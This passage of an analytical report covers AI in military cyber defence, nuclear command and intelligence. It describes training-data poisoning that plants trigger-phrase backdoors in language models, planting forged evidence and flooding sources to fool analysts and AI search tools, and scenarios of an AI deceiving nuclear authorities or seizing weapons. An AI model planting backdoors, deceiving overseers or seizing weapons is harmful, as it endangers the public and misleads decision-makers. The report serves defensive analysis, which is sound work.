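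The intruder may not need to take over the agent. Someone who can make a healthy radar link look infected might get the agent to disconnect it. False alarms could cause the same mistake without an attacker. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and an agent catches every hostile one but wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. Each day it would take about 1,000 mistaken actions and ten correct ones. If stricter settings cut the false alarms to one in a million harmless events but also missed two of the ten attacks, the agent would take eight correct actions a day and about one mistaken one.

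Under the Army's requirements, administrators must be able to set how confident an agent must be before it takes a given kind of action. They must also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending high-level actions within seconds, an "undo" function and a complete record of what each agent did. The undo function can reconnect a radar, but the battery will still have gone ten minutes without data. It would be safer to let agents isolate an office laptop on their own but require a person's approval before they act on a link that carries tracks or orders.

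Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command said in October that, so far, none of the command's own agents had strayed, and he credited tight limits on what they may do. This is good evidence that the limits have worked in narrow roles, but weaker evidence of how the agents will behave once the command loosens those limits.

### Security testing of weapons

Batteries, aircraft and radars rely on computers too, and for decades the Pentagon did little to secure them. The US National Research Council warned in 1991 that disruptions would increase as computer networks grew. The Pentagon largely ignored that and at least five later warnings, according to The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018). The article describes a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The review found that Pentagon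 testers routinely discovered flaws in weapons under development that could prevent the weapons from carrying out their missions. Officials in charge of the same weapons told GAO they believed their systems were secure.

The testers used fairly simple tools and no AI. One two-person team gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. In another test, the intrusion alarm worked, but it showed red so often that the operators had begun ignoring it.

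GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, shows limited progress since then. It covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. Fewer of the major programmes had completed key cybersecurity assessments before the milestones those assessments were meant to inform than a year earlier. Of the 19 programmes on a faster route, intended to deliver within five years, only 4 had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them in time, compared with 3 of 12 the year before.

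These counts measure timing, and a programme that tests late may still end up secure. GAO also used guidance from 2020, which the Pentagon has since replaced. But late testing makes flaws harder to fix if production has already begun. The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber, for example, plans to run two key cybersecurity tests after production starts. Some programmes told GAO they had no zero trust strategy because their weapon had no network connection, but the lack of a connection did not protect the Natanz plant from Stuxnet.

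Independent testers also have fewer staff. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts at the Pentagon's operational testing office (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Some of the office's staff told GAO (2026) they feared the armed services could use the faster route to avoid certain tests.

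Hegseth has defended taking more risk in buying weapons as a way to reduce risk in combat. The argument has some merit, since major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver, and a unit waiting for a new radar has to keep using the old one. It is much weaker for security flaws, because a flaw missed for lack of testing goes into service with the weapon, and an enemy may find it before the military does.

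## Nuclear weapons: warning, launch decision and physical locks

Governments control nuclear weapons more strictly than any other weapon. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that link warning sensors, leaders and nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that American NC3 contains more than 200 separate systems. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its "always/never" requirement, under which an order from the president must always get through, even during an attack, and no weapon may ever detonate without one.

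Nuclear weapons must be launchable when an authorised order is given, and must not be launchable without one. These requirements conflict, because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch could also stop an authorised one. An intruder could block a real order or help bring about an order that nobody should have given. The United States has published a good deal about its procedures, but many technical details are secret.

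### From detection to launch

A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the engines within minutes of lift-off. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain would then track the missiles in mid-flight. An American alert requires detections from at least two independent kinds of sensor, according to Saltini and colleagues.

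*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the series of conferences that officers next hold over secure lines. In the first, they assess the warning, and they stop there if it looks false. If the evidence becomes firmer, a missile attack conference connects the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. The participants follow a script to pass on the important facts quickly and record their decisions.

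The president hears an assessment and a set of options. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase containing war plans and communications equipment. The president can choose a prepared plan, ask for a different one if there is time, or wait. Some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to hear the briefing and decide.

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. This power rests largely on policy tradition, which the government first wrote down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs helps authenticate it and make sure the president understands the consequences, but does not have to agree. Officers must follow only legal orders, although the Congressional Research Service expects doubts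 about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The two-person rule therefore applies to the crews but not to the president's decision, and a president who believed a false warning could give a valid order.

To give the order, the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon and STRATCOM then send the forces a short encrypted order called an emergency action message. It travels by several routes at once, including satellites and aircraft with long trailing antennas that can reach submerged submarines. The crews check the message and prepare their weapons. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but a missile cannot be recalled after launch.

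The ten-minute limit applies only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Submarines at sea might well survive a first strike, so the president could wait until the first explosions or even longer. The US government is deliberately vague about which it would do. Critics of prompt launch want to give up the option so that the president would have to wait for better information. Its defenders reply that the president can already wait, and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. That reply is weaker if the data are forged, because a competent forger would try to make them look unambiguous. Waiting is also risky, because a real attack could destroy land-based missiles and command posts before the president orders a launch.

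### Codes, keys and locks

The codes on the biscuit identify the president to the Pentagon. Launch crews use different codes to check that an order is authentic, comparing the code in the message with one in a sealed authenticator they were given in advance. An AI that imitated the president's voice perfectly would still lack both sets of codes.

The two-person rule requires each officer to check the order independently. A further rule, split knowledge, ensures that no one person knows enough to complete a critical step alone. In the land-based force, two officers in an underground launch centre turn separate keys, and a second launch centre normally has to do the same. This is better than the arrangement at Fideuram, where the finance director relied on the chairman's word, because each launch officer can check the message against a code that neither of them wrote. However, the check confirms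 only where the order came from, and a crew underground cannot tell whether enemy missiles are really on their way.

Permissive action links, or PALs, are electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons. A weapon with a PAL will not arm until it receives the right code. The lock protects against thieves and against crews who act without orders. According to Hays, outside experts believe that only the highest levels of command hold the codes and that they send them with the launch order. If so, an outsider who persuaded or bribed an entire crew still could not arm the weapon. The designers also meant the locks to slow the process and leave time for a last human check.

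### What an intruder could change through a network

| Step | Possible digital interference | What stands in the way | What secrecy prevents outsiders from judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Adding or deleting missile tracks | A second kind of sensor, and calls to the sensor sites | How separate the data feeds really are |
| Conference | Falsifying intelligence, imitating an adviser or cutting a line | Secure lines and a fixed script | How well the lines would resist a live imitation |
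| Decision | Misleading the president | Doubts among advisers, and the option to wait | How far the war plans depend on a quick decision |
| Order | Blocking, delaying or forging a message | Several routes, and authentication codes | Whether an intruder could make the software produce a valid order |
| Crew's action | Falsifying a status display | Sealed codes, two people and physical keys | The exact checks at each kind of base |
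| Weapon | Tampering with the lock's software | The PAL code and mechanical interlocks | How modern locks work |

The early steps look much more exposed than the later ones. An intruder trying to cause a launch would probably have a better chance by deceiving the president than by impersonating the president, because a deceived president would supply the codes.

The risk that an intruder could forge the launch order itself is the hardest to judge. Saltini and colleagues list software that quickly composes an authenticated order after a person has made the decision. If a person must enter a secret code kept outside the computer each time, an intruder in that software could garble or delay an order but could not create one. But if the computer stores everything needed to create an order, protection against forgery depends on that computer's security. Public descriptions do not make clear which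 arrangement the United States uses.

Many parts of NC3 began as analogue equipment, which gives a network attacker few ways in. The Pentagon is replacing them with digital systems, which will change the risks. Cortino and Murphy write that nuclear communications will rely more on internet-like networks, which may not have been tested under all wartime conditions. The old equipment cannot be kept indefinitely, because spare parts and people who understand it become harder to find.

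Interference could be dangerous even if it caused no false missile warnings. According to Hays, some satellites that would carry nuclear orders mostly carry ordinary military messages. If a country disrupted them to win a conventional battle, its enemy might think a nuclear strike was about to follow. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks could cause this kind of misunderstanding, and that the wrong country might be blamed. An AI agent that only explored such a network could cause the same alarm if someone discovered it during a crisis.

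### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks several times during the Cold War. None of the three best-known cases involved AI or an intruder.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. The Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces saw it too. Simulated attack data, meant for training and tests, had got into the live system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then contacted the people running the satellites and radars, who had seen no launches. The warning never went beyond the first conference. The Air Force later moved this kind of testing to a separate site.

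On 3 June 1980, screens at the Pentagon and the bomber headquarters showed a changing number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff saw no sign of an attack, and the sensors had detected nothing. The false alarm recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a chip worth less than a dollar in a communications device at NORAD. To test the line, the device constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Engineers changed the test messages and added error checks.

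The Soviet case was different because the sensors themselves were wrong. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Tension was high, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not be certain. He doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engines.

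In both American cases, several headquarters saw an attack at once, which might have looked like confirmation, but all their information had come through the same faulty equipment. The officers discovered the mistake by checking the sensors directly. Petrov couldn't do that, so he asked himself whether the attack made sense.

Changing totals and an attack with only five missiles both looked odd, but an intruder who studied all three cases could avoid those mistakes. It would be harder to silence or imitate every sensor crew when headquarters called.

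### When a second alarm adds nothing

Statisticians use Bayes' theorem to work out how much an alarm should change a person's beliefs. Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring during any eight-hour shift, or about once every 91 years. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one shift in 1,000, or about once a year. These figures are invented, and the real error rates are secret.

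Over 100 million shifts, there would be 1,000 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, so the chance that any one of them signals an attack is about 1%. In the terms of the theorem:

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

If a second sensor had the same error rates and failed independently of the first, both would go off in about 980 of the real attacks, but they would give a false alarm in the same shift only about 100 times. When both go off, the chance of a real attack is therefore 980 in 1,080, or about 91%. This is why the United States requires two kinds of sensor.

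If a single fault or intruder controls both feeds, both alarms always go off together. There are again about 100,000 false alarms, and the chance that an attack is real stays near 1%. Operators who think the feeds are independent will still believe it is 91%.

| Alarms | Chance of a real attack in normal times (1 in 100,000 before the alarm) | Chance in a crisis (1 in 1,000 before the alarm) |
|---|---|---|
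| One sensor | 1% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors | 91% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors that share one false alarm in ten | 9% | 91% |
| Two sensors that share every false alarm | 1% | 50% |

The third row may be the most realistic, because two systems that differ in most ways can still share a communications link or software. In normal times, even this modest overlap lowers the chance that an attack is real from 91% to 9%.

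The crisis column shows why an intruder would wait for a time of high tension. When leaders already fear an attack, two alarms from one source would seem to them almost certain proof of one, although the true chance would be about even. The calculation is also too optimistic, because it treats false alarms as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. If an intruder can trigger both alarms at will, no fixed rate applies, and officers would have to estimate the chance that someone has broken in.

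Merging data makes this harder to judge. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that NORAD uses a program called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. The program lets operators assess threats faster and notice things they would miss on separate screens. But, like the track-matching software in air defence, it could spread one fault to the whole picture. Commanders can limit this danger by keeping at least one route from each kind of sensor that bypasses the program, even if only a telephone line to the radar crew.

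### Language models playing national leaders

A president needs advice on how to respond to an attack warning, as well as the warning data itself. Researchers have tested how language models handle such decisions by having them play leaders in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

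*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes both experiments and reports longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing one side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew about the accident.

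Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude used nuclear weapons at least once in 12 of those cases, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the accident rule escalated its choice of a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. When one side took a nuclear step, including threats, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

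GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of six cases without a deadline and in all eight cases with one. This is worrying because the president may have ten minutes to decide whether to launch. But Payne notes that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The games cannot show what a model would do if it controlled real weapons, or how a president would respond to its advice. The models were playing assigned characters in a contest that always had a winner, and may have treated nuclear weapons as game pieces. There were no human players, so it's unclear whether a group of officials would have shown more restraint under the same rules. The sample was also small, at 21 games, and all three models were out of date by December 2026.

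The United States does not plan to let a model make the launch decision, so the results matter more for how a model might advise a president. If concessions never appear in a model's reasoning, its list of options could omit them. Officials could test for this before using a model by checking whether it suggests ways to back down in crises where experienced diplomats would suggest them.

### Whether a nuclear war could end humanity

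In a 2025 analysis, RAND, an American research organisation, considered what would happen if an AI started a nuclear war. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction, then looked for scenarios that would disprove it.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that even an AI able to launch all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Fires in the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer still calls such a war cataclysmic. The team found engineered pandemics a more plausible route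 to extinction.

According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction, by any route, only if it adopted that goal, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept operating after society had collapsed. The last condition would be especially hard to meet in a nuclear war, which would destroy many of the power stations and data centres that an AI runs on. This difficulty does not protect against an AI that misjudges the consequences, or against people who use an AI to start a war.

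*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a critical reply posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the full RAND report treats two routes to nuclear use as serious risks: an AI might deceive people with authority over the weapons, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons themselves. RAND ruled out extinction mainly because it expected people to survive a nuclear winter, so its conclusion offers little reassurance about the risk of an AI starting a nuclear war.

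### Where AI is entering nuclear command

Nuclear warning has relied on automation since the 1950s, when the American SAGE network used large computers to process radar data. By the 1970s, satellites were automatically recognising the heat of missile engines. According to Mishra and Reiner, most AI in today's systems is still narrow, meaning each program does one task, such as spotting a launch or predicting when equipment will fail. Planners have generally preferred programs that always give the same output for the same input, because engineers can check them thoroughly, which is much harder to do with a language model.

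STRATCOM wants to use more AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support, and to a lesser extent for updating target lists. They think it highly likely that work to integrate advanced AI has already begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with American nuclear weapons laboratories. These collaborations are weak evidence, since the laboratories do not run the warning system and the companies described their projects as research and risk assessment.

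Supporters of AI in NC3 argue that it could give leaders more time. Hays suggests that a well-designed system could clarify warning data sooner, which would allow a longer conference with more advisers. AI could also find intruders in the network and send messages around damaged links faster than people can.

One argument against using AI to detect missile attacks is the lack of real data. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers have to train and test these systems on simulations. The simulations may leave out something that matters in a real crisis, such as the sunlight on clouds that caused a false alarm in 1983. An enemy could also poison the training data, and automation bias may keep staff from questioning a system with a long record of being right.

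Faster analysis may not leave more time for thought either, because commanders may come to expect faster decisions. If an AI saved three minutes and officers used them to call the radar sites, a mistaken launch would become less likely, but if the AI's assessment replaced those calls, it would remove the check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### Commitments to human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to ...". Congress set out a similar policy in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under this policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions".

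In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia were among the countries that voted against it. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons in general had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework that obliges nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

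These promises are hard to verify because no government will let a rival inspect its command software. But leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep humans in charge of the launch decision, since a machine that could start a war without them would also threaten their power and survival.

The wording is a bigger weakness, because a government could keep a promise of human control over the decision while AI produced every missile track, summary and option that its leader saw. STRATCOM goes further by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, but it does not specify what that person must check. A stricter rule would require someone to speak to the crews of two different kinds of sensor before the president receives any options.

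## Intelligence: how fabricated evidence reaches decision-makers

A government owns the radars and satellites that warn it of missiles, so its officers can call the crews and ask what they see. But much of its other intelligence comes from sources it doesn't control, such as informants, foreign newspapers, commercial satellite companies and social media, where anyone can plant a story.

### One forged picture, from collection to briefing

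Suppose someone uses an AI agent to convince a government that its neighbour is preparing to attack. The agent fakes a satellite picture of missile launchers leaving their garrison and posts it online while posing as an amateur analyst.

The intelligence cycle begins with a question. In this case, a minister has asked whether the neighbour's missiles have moved, which helps the forger because staff are already looking for a picture like the forged one. Collection from public sources is largely automatic. Software copies news sites, social media and commercial data feeds around the clock and takes in false material as readily as true, so the forged picture can be collected without any fault or mistake.

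Processing is mostly automatic too. Programs translate captions, remove duplicates and label the objects in images. A program may correctly label six launchers in the picture, but that doesn't establish that six launchers moved. The main danger at this stage is that the database keeps the label and loses the context, such as the fact that the account that posted the picture was opened last week.

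Analysts still make the judgements, with growing help from software. The CIA said in 2023 that it was building a chatbot-style tool to help analysts search public material. An analyst at a large agency can request a new picture from the government's own satellites, which is the best check because the forger cannot put real launchers on the ground. The forgery goes undetected only if the satellites are busy, clouds block their view, or the analyst thinks the existing evidence is good enough. Many smaller countries have no such satellites and must buy pictures from companies.

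People write and deliver the briefing and have to keep it short, so "one unverified picture suggests" can easily become "imagery suggests". A reviewer who asks what the evidence is would catch the problem. The forger therefore succeeds only if both the analyst and the reviewer make mistakes, unless the minister asks for raw reports or sees the picture on a phone.

### Flooding public sources

One post from a new account will not convince a careful analyst, so the agent might surround it with hundreds of articles and eyewitness comments, each worded differently enough to pass the duplicate filter. This much material can also hide true evidence. If residents near the garrison post photographs of launchers still parked there, those photographs may end up on the thirtieth page of search results.

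The agent could also imitate people whom analysts and journalists trust. Independent open-source analysts earned that trust by using public satellite images to get around censorship. During the 2026 war with Iran, fake accounts posed as open-source analysts and passed off AI-generated material as genuine, according to The Decoder.

Flooding may work better on AI search tools than on people. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of its tests. Other researchers later found a much lower rate, and thought the chatbots used the network mainly when little else had been written on a subject. If they are right, flooding works best on obscure subjects, such as a remote garrison. An agency can reduce the risk by having its tools give little weight to new sites and to sites with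 no reporters of their own.

### Forged satellite pictures

Early in the 2026 war, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures of an American radar in Qatar that Iran had supposedly destroyed. Chopra (2026) reported in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that the "after" picture was an AI-altered version of a year-old Google Earth image of an American base in Bahrain.

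Fact-checkers exposed it with tools that anyone can use. According to DW, the "before" picture matched the Google Earth image down to the positions of the vehicles, and the buildings had changed shape in the "after" picture. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI products add to their images.

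However, Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, and DW notes that genuine pictures from the companies Planet Labs and Airbus show damage there. An analyst who exposed the forgery and concluded that the attack had failed would have been wrong, because a forged picture isn't evidence for or against the event it shows. PolitiFact reports that Iran's embassy in Austria also used an AI-generated picture, of a bloodstained backpack, to illustrate a real event, a strike on an Iranian girls' school that officials said killed more than 170 people.

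Genuine pictures were also hard to get. Planet Labs, the largest commercial operator, was delaying the release of its high-resolution pictures of the region by two weeks, according to Hvylya, which cites The Economist. That may have denied Iran useful information about its strikes, but it also left outsiders without recent pictures to check a forgery against. The delay would hardly have affected a government with its own satellites, but a newspaper or a small state would have had to wait or guess whether a picture was real.

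Widespread forgery can also lead people to reject real evidence. One account on X dismissed a New York Times photograph of huge crowds in Tehran as AI-generated, but PolitiFact found it was authentic. An agency that made the same mistake about a picture of launchers could miss an attack.

### Poisoning the AI tools analysts use

Data poisoning targets the analyst's software. If a tool searches current documents before it answers, a planted article can affect its answers as soon as the agency collects it, but staff can remove the article once they find it. Poisoning a model's training data takes longer, because the article has to be online when the developer gathers that data. The effect is also much harder to remove, because deleting the article doesn't change a model already trained on it.

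In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues), the largest experiment so far on this second kind of poisoning. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The experiment found that the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share.

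The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. This did not work with 100 planted documents, but it worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

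The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. Planting 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, was enough, although they made up only 0.00016% of that data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to plant about 155,000 documents.

In smaller tests, the team got a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also retrained two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

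Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the switch to German slowly weakened. They did not try complex behaviours, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, and leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. They also did not plant a false belief about the world, so the experiment gives no estimate of how many documents that would take. An analyst would notice gibberish at once but could miss for months that a model's summaries always played down one country's missiles.

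Large models may get less protection against tampering from the volume of their training data than people have hoped. Attackers can also get at that data, because much of it comes from the public web. One estimate is that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one typical training set.

Developers can filter training data and search the finished model for odd behaviour. An agency can ask models from two developers the same question, but both models may have learned from the same planted pages. Linking each statement to its source document is more useful, as in military command.

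### The India-Pakistan fighting of May 2025

India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, about two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two nuclear-armed states fought until a ceasefire on 10 May, while false material spread on both sides.

On 8 May a video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. According to The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK*, it seemed to splice fabricated content into real footage of a news conference he had given that day. An account that follows open-source intelligence said the same day that AI had probably altered the video. The next afternoon, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) reported that Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley, had confirmed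 the video was fake. By then it had fooled some news outlets, which Alt News found had reported the admission as real and then deleted their stories.

Another fake reached Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister. From 10 May people shared an image of a fake Daily Telegraph front page that called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Several days later Dar quoted it in the Senate, where members cheered. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn exposed it within hours of the speech, according to OdishaBytes. The Telegraph confirmed that the headline was not in its archives, and Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* notes that the page misspelt the Telegraph's web address. Dar could have checked the real front page online, as Geo News' *Fact-Check* did. The image was so widespread that it may have reached him without passing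 through any intelligence agency.

Much of the false material did not require AI. Full Fact's *India-Pakistan misinformation circulates online following air strikes* traced pictures said to show buildings burning in the Pakistani city of Sialkot to Israeli strikes on Gaza in 2021. Pakistan's state news agency reported that India had fired six ballistic missiles and that five had landed in the Indian city of Amritsar. *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025), from the Indian outlet Newslaundry, calls the report entirely fictitious. One Indian account told its followers to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", according to Global Voices (2025).

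*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) makes the most alarming claim about the conflict, that AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media, along with forged satellite pictures of destroyed airfields. This claim also has the weakest support. The paper links to another commentary, and no recording or fact-check has established that it happened.

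No public evidence connects a military decision to any of these fakes. They show that AI-made material can deceive newsrooms for hours and a senior minister for days. We can learn much less from them about the two countries' intelligence agencies, which do not publish what they believed in a crisis. Even a quick fact-checker may take a day to correct a video, and missiles could cross that border in minutes.

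The campaign also continued after the fighting ended. In November 2025, hours after an Indian pilot died in a crash at the Dubai Air Show, a fake video appeared to show India's air force chief criticising the government over the jet. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, connected the video to a group of X accounts whose metadata pointed to Pakistan.

### Three breaches in November 2026

The fakes from 2025 and the Iran war came from outside intelligence agencies' systems. An intruder inside an agency's systems could read or alter its information.

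On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an open-source analysis system. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) confirmed that the breach affected the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Ma reports that it also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures. A source told Starks that the exposure was limited and that the hackers did not reach classified networks or information. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) says the hackers reportedly used Artex, a platform that can run any large language model and automates several stages of an intrusion. Artex is made in China, but this does not show who used it.

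Hackers apparently attacked the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) on 19 November, according to Greig's *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (2026). Police across the United States use this database to look up fugitives, missing people and stolen property. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) reported two days later that the scope was still unclear.

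FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, announced its own breach on 24 November. It collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and passes them to investigators. An intruder had reached "a limited subset" of its systems, and FinCEN took some of them offline. A spokesperson said there was no evidence that the intruder had entered the databases of bank reports or company owners. Otto noted in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (2026) that the agency had not said whether anyone took or altered data.

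| System | Known access in late November | Theft | Alteration | What would expose a false record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source analysis system | Some unclassified information | Information exposed, amount unknown | No public report of any | The original publication |
| FBI crime database (NCIC) | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | A call to the police force that entered the record |
| FinCEN | A limited subset of systems | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The bank's own copy of its report |

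A stolen NCIC record could warn a fugitive that the police are looking for him, while an altered one could get an innocent driver arrested. The FBI's procedures already provide a check against alteration by requiring officers to verify a record with the agency that entered it before they act (Sabin, 2026, *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*).

That rule works well against an added record, but a deleted record, like a deleted radar track, gives an officer no reason to check. To find deletions, the FBI would have to compare the whole database with the records that local forces keep, or with a backup that the intruder could not reach. FinCEN could do the same with the banks' copies. If someone deceived a bank's staff, the bank could send FinCEN a false report through the normal portal, and comparing copies would not reveal it.

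### Several reports from one origin

Suppose an analyst now has five reports that the neighbour's launchers have moved: a newspaper article, a television item, a post by a respected amateur, a message from an allied service and a summary from the agency's own AI tool. If the newspaper relied on the forged picture and the others relied on the newspaper, the analyst has only one source. Two missile alarms with a shared fault create the same false confidence, but the fault is harder to find here because honest people passed the story on.

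Something similar happened without AI before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when forged documents obtained in Italy described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. Italian intelligence began sending Washington reports based on them in late 2001, and France later told American officials that it also had information about an attempted purchase. UN inspectors found in March 2003 that the documents were forged. One letter bore the signature of a minister who had left office about a decade earlier. A Senate inquiry later found that the French assessment rested on the same documents. Britain maintained that it had separate evidence, but the forgeries had made the claim look better supported for more than a year.

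An AI agent would probably have got the minister's name right. It would have more trouble hiding that its reports had a common origin. Scholars of old manuscripts infer that two copies with the same mistake probably descend from the same text, and an analyst can apply the same reasoning to reports. An AI can reword a story a hundred times, but if every version gives the same wrong number of launchers, the versions probably have one author.

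The analyst can also ask how each reporter got the information. Agencies often won't answer, because they protect their informants even from allies. But an allied service could at least say whether its report came from a public picture, without revealing anything more.

### Grading, analytic standards and signed records

Many Western agencies and police forces grade reports with a letter and a number. The letter, from A to F, rates the source's reliability, and the number, from 1 to 6, rates the information itself. F and 6 mean "cannot be judged." The forged launcher picture should start at F6. A 1 means that other sources have confirmed the information, so false corroboration can move a forgery from 6 to 1. Anyone who assigns a 1 therefore needs to record which sources confirmed the information and where each of them got it.

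An AI agent could also exploit source grading by posting accurate reports from one account for a year, earning a good letter grade for reliability, and then posting one false report. Human informants have deceived agencies this way, but an AI could run hundreds of such accounts at once.

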